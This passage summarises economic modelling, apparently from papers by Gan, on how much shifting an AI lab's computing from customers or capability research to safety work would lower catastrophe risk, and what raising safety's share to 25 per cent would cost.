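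Gan's companion paper on allocating computing power also finds that spending on safety can lower the chance of catastrophe considerably when long delays are ruled out. In its model, a regulator oversees a single lab that isn't racing anyone, and moves computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, when safety knowledge has the longest time to be useful. Customers give up services worth about two months of what they would normally receive during the takeoff period. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger is lower to begin with. Also allowing the regulator to slow capability research by up to 12 months improves the result by less than one percentage point.

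The same paper compares customers and capability research as sources of computing power for extra safety work. Taking it from research delays both better models and the point at which the lab can switch its research computers to serving customers, so taking it from customers is cheaper in the main example. Taking some from research becomes cheaper when research uses more than about 64 per cent of the lab's computing power, because a cut then causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its computing goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so on these assumptions it would be cheaper to take some of the extra safety computing from capability research.

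Raising safety work from 4 to 25 per cent of a company's computing would take far more money than a better-run contest would free. It would cost a company with Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 about $3.8 billion a year. It would cost three licensees of that size $11 billion a year in total, about twenty times the $560 million that firms in the worked example would voluntarily spend once per licensing round.
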